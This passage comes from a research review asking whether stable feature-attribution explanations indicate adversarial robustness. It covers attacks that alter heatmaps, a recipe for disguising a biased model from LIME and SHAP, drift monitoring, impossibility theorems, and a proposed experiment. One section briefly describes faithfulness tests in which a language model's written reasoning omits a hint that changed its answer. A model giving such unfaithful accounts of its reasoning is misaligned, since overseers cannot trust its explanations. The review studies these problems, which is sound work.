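The attack should directly lower the detector's score s, using the detector's own calculation. This means averaging over many draws of the noise for PASA, and attacking every explanation method at once for an ensemble. Where the score has no useful gradient, as with masking, the attacker can use a smooth approximation or a search that needs only the score. The evaluator should also include attacks, budgets and confidence levels that were not used to set up the detector, because ML-LOO and PASA both failed on some of these.

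Measuring the false alarm rate takes a much larger sample than measuring the detection rate. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.03 percentage points takes about 40,000 clean inputs. These inputs should come from the traffic the detector will receive and include some that the classifier gets wrong.

Finally, the evaluator needs to test whether the explanation improves detection. They can build a second detector from the logits alone, set it to the same false alarm rate and run an equally well-adapted attack against it. If the joint success rate is no higher than for the full detector, the attributions add computation without improving protection.

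## Whether stable explanations show that a model is robust

An attack either keeps or flips a model's label, and it either leaves the explanation much the same or moves it. If the label and the explanation always changed together, an evaluator could judge robustness from the explanation. In fact, all four combinations occur:

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation moves |
|---|---|---|
| Label kept | Gradient of the three-feature model at ε = 0.1 | Photographs altered to change only the heatmap |
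| Label flipped | Gradient of the three-feature model at ε = 0.2 | SHAP values of the three-feature model at ε = 0.2 |

The gradient of the three-feature model is (2, −1, 0.5) for every input, so a gradient explanation can't change, whatever the attack budget. Yet the label flips once the budget exceeds about 0.17. At a budget of ε = 0.2, the SHAP values change by a total of 0.7. Two evaluators studying the same attack on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used gradients and the other used SHAP. On deep networks, ADV² also flipped labels while leaving heatmaps nearly unchanged.

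These examples prove that a model can have stable explanations without being robust, or be robust without having stable explanations, but they don't show how often either happens. Stability could still be a useful indicator of robustness if such cases were rare, or if they arose only when someone deliberately produced them.

### Moving the explanation and keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked explanations directly. With I for the explanation and D for a measure of difference, their search is

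max D(I(x), I(x′)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) = f(x)

The attack changes the input in 300 small steps and, from the inputs that kept the label, returns the one whose explanation changed most. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moves the heatmap's centre of mass, and a third shifts the heatmap to a region that the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a truck, the third version moved the heatmap's focus to a cloud above the truck.

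On 512 ImageNet photographs, these attacks changed heatmaps far more than random noise did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate. But noise that randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 still left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000, whichever method produced the heatmap. A large change in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and even weaker evidence that the model is about to fail.

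A small input change δ can alter the heatmap without altering the label. It changes the score by about the gradient times δ, and the gradient itself by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A change at right angles to the gradient therefore barely affects the score but can still turn the gradient. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is constant.

Ghorbani and colleagues give a linear score followed by a curved function as the simplest model whose explanation an attacker can change, but the attacker can change only the explanation's size. If we pass the three-feature score through the S-shaped function from logistic regression, the attack at ε = 0.2 raises every entry of the gradient by 9%. The experiments normalise each heatmap to a fixed total, which removes this change.

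Ghorbani and colleagues also caution that a fragile explanation isn't necessarily wrong. The gradient correctly describes the network's local slope at both the original and the perturbed input, and the slope differs between them. But this difference doesn't mean that the decision boundary is close.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, dispensed with gradients and repeated steps. Their attacker needs only the model's predictions and explanations:

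1. Find the class that the model ranks second for the original image.
2. Take an image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence.
3. Select the features with the largest positive attributions in that second image.
4. Blend a small fraction of their values into the original image.

The next table gives results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, with a blend of 3%. The change in the explanation is the total absolute change divided by the size of the original explanation. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer.

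| Model and share of positive features copied | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% | 27% | 29% | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| ResNet-18, 20% | 49% | 42% | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| ViT-B16, 5% | 54% | 23% | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |
| ViT-B16, 20% | 89% | 41% | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

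Pesce and colleagues report that the attack clearly changes the explanations more than noise does. This holds for the transformer, but on ResNet-18, when the attack copied 1% or 5% of the features, noise changed the explanations more than the attack did at every blending strength.

With stronger blends, the transformer's predictions were steadier than ResNet-18's, but its explanations changed much more. Ranking the two networks by explanation stability would therefore have put them in the wrong order for prediction stability. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and a change in confidence is not the same as robust accuracy.

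Attacks of this kind have been much less successful on security data. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried two attacks that alter a record to change its explanation. Under the first, the rank correlation between the original and altered explanations stayed above 0.92. The second failed completely on phishing, intrusion and malware data and succeeded on 8% of 50 records of online shops. It may be premature to conclude that explanations of tabular data are stable, because a failed attack on an explanation needs the same checks as a failed attack on a label. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the second attack without the original code, and its inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on Android malware.

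### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

So far the attacker has changed the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, changed the model. The variants that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this:

1. Alter real records in the way that LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a detector to distinguish the altered records from the real ones.
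3. Answer real-looking inputs with the model f that the developer wants to use, and the rest with a harmless model ψ.

The combined model is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

In the experiments, f used only a sensitive feature, such as race in the COMPAS records of US defendants, and ψ used one unrelated feature. The table shows how often the disguise kept the sensitive feature from ranking first in the explanation, and how often the combined model made the same prediction as f on unseen records.

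| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Agreement with f, LIME version | Agreement with f, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool, and fooling it changed up to a quarter of the predictions. The attack fooled LIME only when the detector's F1 score, which combines its precision and recall, was above about 0.8. It began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but hiding the feature completely required a very accurate detector.

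Slack and colleagues wanted to show that a developer could hide discrimination, but their disguised model also matters for robustness. Changing the race recorded for a COMPAS defendant flips the model's label, provided that the record still looks real. In one example, LIME's coefficient for race was −0.42 for the original model and 0 for the disguised one. Since ψ, the component used for records that look artificial, handles nearly all of LIME's queries both before and after race is changed, the explanation should hardly change when the label flips.

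The disguise could also mislead an attack test. An attack that produces unrealistic records would mostly test ψ, so the measured robust accuracy would mostly describe a model that makes no real decisions. Attacks restricted to valid, realistic records are the better test here.

Mia and Pritom found that the construction still works on all four security datasets and all four kinds of model they tried. They also tested an attack that uses an unrepresentative set of background records for SHAP's baseline, leaving the model and the explained records unchanged. In one intrusion classifier, this reversed the direction of a feature's average contribution.

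Evaluators who test their own model and choose the baseline have little reason to worry about either trick. The tricks are a risk when a vendor offers stable explanations as proof that its product is robust.

### Robust training and clearer gradients

The best evidence for a link between explanations and robustness comes from adversarial training. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) starts from the observation that the gradient heatmaps of robust networks show the structures of the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. It measures this as the alignment between the image x and the gradient g.

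For a linear model without a constant term, robustness (the L2 distance from the input x to the decision boundary) and alignment (the length of x's projection onto the gradient g) both equal |g · x| / ‖g‖. For the three-feature model, this is 0.6 / 2.29, or about 0.26. The paper found that the connection between alignment and robustness in neural networks grows stronger as the network becomes more linear.

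*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) restates a bound on the linearised robustness of nonlinear networks, which is the distance to the boundary if the scores were linear. This robustness can't exceed the alignment of the network's gradients plus an error term, so when the error term is small, a robust network must have well-aligned gradients. A network with well-aligned gradients may still not be robust, because its robustness can be below this upper limit.

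Alignment between the gradient and the input is also different from stability. A linear model's gradient is the same at every input, whether or not it resembles the input. Claims that robust models are "more interpretable" often don't distinguish between a heatmap that looks sensible to people, one that concentrates on few pixels, and one that stays the same when the input changes.

The evidence for the first was thin in 2020. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that it rested mostly on visualisations and that a proper test would need human subjects. For the other two, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites a recent finding that adversarial training makes heatmaps sparser and more stable under input changes, but can make them less stable on the output side.

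A causal link would be more convincing if changing a model's explanations also changed its robustness. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested this by adding two terms to the training loss. One rewards gradients that point in the same direction as an interpretable target map, and the other keeps the gradients small. The second term is a confounder because smaller gradients can improve robustness by themselves, so a fair control would use that term alone.

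Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that explanations can become steadier without training the model against attacks. They argue that a high learning rate steers training towards solutions where the network's gradient changes slowly with the input. They report results for ResNet-50 on a small set of photographs, using a sensitivity score that measures how far an attack can turn the gradient heatmap, less a penalty for changing the model's output. Lower scores mean steadier explanations.

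| Training method | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation function, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

In Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison of methods, the network with the steadiest explanations was guessing at random. Adversarial training, the only method compared that was designed to make predictions robust, produced explanations about twice as sensitive as those produced with a high learning rate. The comparison covered only clean accuracy, sensitivity and computation required, so it doesn't show whether the networks with steadier explanations also withstood more attacks on their predicted labels.

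Whether explanations appear stable again depends on the explanation method. In a vision transformer, a higher learning rate made gradient explanations more stable. But explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine parts of the image, tended to become more sensitive. The researchers attribute this to how softmax normalises those weights.

### Separating the explainer from the network

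When an explanation changes, the network's behaviour may have changed or the explanation method may be too sensitive. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that most stability measures do not distinguish between the two. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 caused it to misclassify 85%. If the explanations for those misclassified images also changed, they may have correctly reflected a change in the network's behaviour.

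Their alternative compares explanations only between inputs for which the network gives similar outputs. The altered input must stay close to the original, keep its label and have a similar logit for the predicted class. They train a small image generator for each picture to find such inputs, then average the L2 distance between the explanations.

Kiourti and colleagues tested a new sensitivity measure on well-trained and badly trained networks for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays. An existing measure ranked the explanation methods differently for good and bad networks, whereas the new one ranked them the same way for both. They take this as a sign that they have isolated the weakness of the explanation method itself.

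That may be too generous. The experiment compared raw distances across methods that use different units, and a method with small attributions would have a small distance on any network. Normalising each method's attributions first would show whether the order stays the same. The experiment also allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, and additivity could require the attributions to drift a good deal over that range. A badly trained network is not necessarily less robust than a well-trained one, so the experiment didn't vary robustness directly.

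The separation is still useful, but it creates a problem for robustness diagnostics. A measure that isolates the explainer should have the same value for robust and fragile networks, so it can't tell them apart. Kiourti and colleagues consider a measure biased if it does respond to the network's robustness. Stability also doesn't reliably indicate the quality of explanations. In their tests, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method but the least faithful.

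### Does drift give an early warning?

Several studies make the more modest claim that explanations change before performance falls. Baviskar compared the credit-scoring network's SHAP values before and after an attack, reports that their similarity often dropped before the network's AUC did, and suggests using this drop as an early warning.

The published results don't show that SHAP values drift before AUC falls. Baviskar gives no similarity figures, only the direction of the change at ε = 0.05, where AUC had already fallen substantially. Even at 0.01, the smallest attack budget tested, AUC had dropped from 0.735 to about 0.71. The study would need a budget at which SHAP values have clearly changed and AUC has not.

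There is probably an attack budget at which explanations drift but accuracy has not yet fallen, but finding it would prove little. Scores change before labels flip, and additive explanations have to change with the scores, so both will usually change before accuracy falls. It would be more useful to compare drift with the model's margin, which is the distance of the score from the threshold.

In a linear model the margin wins easily. Here are three inputs to the three-feature model, attacked with a budget too small to flip any of them:

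| Input | Score before the attack | Total SHAP drift at ε = 0.05 | Budget that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.06 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.175 | 0.51 |

Explanation drift is the same for all three inputs, even though the first is about to fail and the third is nine times as far from the decision boundary. The margin ranks them in the correct order.

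Between models, the margin alone is not enough. Multiplying every weight by 100 multiplies the margin by 100 and leaves the flipping budget unchanged. Drift also grows by a factor of 100, so the ratio of the two still works:

flipping budget ≈ margin × ε / total drift

For the middle input this gives 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.175, or 0.17. Drift adds information to the margin here only because it equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An evaluator with white-box access can compute that sum in one backward pass, and one without it can use the fall in the score. SHAP is worth using only if it predicts better than these alternatives, which take less computation.

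Deployed models also face unintentional changes, such as covariate drift, a shift in the distribution of the inputs after training. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, studied this drift by adding Gaussian noise to the test data, or by rescaling and shifting the features at random ("uniform" noise). They compared the five features with the largest average SHAP values before and after these changes.

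| Data, model and noise | AUC before | AUC after | Features still in the top five | Features in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random forest, Gaussian | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| Consumer spending, XGBoost, uniform | 0.854 | 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
| Consumer spending, random forest, Gaussian | 0.870 | 0.870 | 5 | 5 |
| COMPAS, random forest, uniform | 0.708 | 0.707 | 5 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime, XGBoost, uniform | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4 | 1 |

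The first two rows are misses, because performance fell considerably while the TreeSHAP ranking stayed exactly the same. Zafar and colleagues also count the third row as a miss because the data had changed, but performance didn't fall, so it isn't a miss for someone monitoring performance. In the fourth row, the ranking changed although performance barely fell.

The SHAP values may have moved in the first two rows without changing the top-five ranking. The results are therefore stronger evidence against monitoring rankings than against monitoring the SHAP values themselves. The study's remedy combines SHAP with three other signals, and it raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including those where AUC barely changed. The study did not test it on unchanged data, so its false alarm rate is unknown. One of the added signals is a simple decision tree refitted to the model's predictions on the new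 data, and such trees can change a good deal with each refit.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that someone using a single SHAP or Integrated Gradients explanation can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input. This holds if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. The result applies to any attribution method that is additive and "linear", meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

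The single-tree example showed that SHAP can give a fragile input and a robust one the same attribution. It can also fail to distinguish a fragile model from a robust one. Suppose one tree's score switches from −1 to +1 when the feature reaches 0.50, and another's when it reaches 0.98. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the feature's SHAP value is 2 in both trees, but lowering the input by 0.4 doesn't change the first tree's prediction, while lowering it by 0.03 changes the second's.

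The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case over all models in the class. Trained networks might be more regular than that, but the same paper also found failures in experiments on eight datasets. Linear models are an exception, and the plain gradient remains reliable for infinitesimally small changes, but these exceptions don't help much with deep networks and perturbations of realistic size.

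The theorem does not fully apply to drift because drift uses explanations at two inputs, which together give the change in the model's score. But running the model on both inputs gives that change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. An attack is a directed way of doing this to test robustness.

The impossibility result by Caraker and colleagues for correlated features concerns the stability of explanations across retraining, not under attack. Averaging SHAP values over many retrained models restores that stability but leaves some features tied. The average also does not describe any single model that an attacker would face.

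Their analysis also shows that the training algorithm affects stability. When two equally useful features have correlation ρ, gradient boosting favours one over the other by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 2.8 when ρ = 0.8. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. A forest's explanations may therefore be more stable than XGBoost's across random seeds for reasons unrelated to attacks.

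### Written reasoning and user trust

Language models can also explain an answer in words, and the four cases apply to these explanations too. One kind of faithfulness test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours a wrong option, and checks whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the answer flips and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the explanation omits the cause of the error. Another kind shortens the reasoning or inserts a mistake into it, then checks whether the final answer changes. An answer that never changes suggests that the model didn't depend on the text. Sounding plausible is not enough to pass either test. Baviskar's "Semantic Robustness Index" nevertheless rewards plausibility and consistency in rationales that a separate language model writes for the credit-scoring network. These rationales can change or stay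 the same for reasons unrelated to the network.

A 2024 thesis from the University of Tartu measured user trust. People can trust a fragile model or distrust a robust one, so trust ratings can't substitute for measuring robust accuracy.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of the studies above compares explanation stability with robust accuracy across a large set of models while accounting for simpler predictors. Such an experiment is feasible with existing tools:

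1. Train at least 100 models on one dataset, varying the architecture, learning rate, strength of adversarial training and random seed. Exclude models with accuracy close to chance.
2. Measure each model's robust accuracy with several strong attacks, combined input by input, and adapt the attacks where a model masks its gradients.
3. Measure explanation drift on separate inputs, with a budget so small that almost no labels flip. Use the same class, baseline and output units for every model.
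4. Record each model's clean accuracy, average margin and average gradient size.
5. Rank the models on every measure and test whether drift still predicts robust accuracy once the other measures are held fixed.

Step 3 keeps flipped labels out because average drift would otherwise rise with the attack's success rate.

For step 5, the evaluator can use a partial rank correlation. With D for drift, R for robust accuracy, M for margin and r for the rank correlation between two of them:

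r(D, R given M) = [r(D, R) − r(D, M) × r(R, M)] / √[(1 − r(D, M)²) × (1 − r(R, M)²)]

Suppose drift has a correlation of −0.6 with robust accuracy and −0.7 with the margin, and the margin has a correlation of 0.8 with robust accuracy. The partial correlation between drift and robust accuracy, controlling for the margin, is then only −0.09, so the margin accounts for almost all of the apparent link. The same calculation can also control for clean accuracy and gradient size.

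The number of models limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. With two control variables, the 95% margin of error for a partial correlation near zero is roughly 0.3 with 50 models and 0.14 with 200. Models that differ only in their seed are similar, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the evaluator should estimate it by resampling whole training recipes instead of single models. A good further test would fit the relationship on some recipes and predict the robust accuracy of models trained with others, because a relationship that holds only among adversarially trained networks would be misleading when applied to other models.

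The evaluator should also repeat the analysis for individual inputs, to test whether explanation drift at a small perturbation budget predicts which labels flip at a larger one better than the margin divided by the gradient size does. Running both analyses with gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would show whether any link holds across explanation methods or appears with only one.
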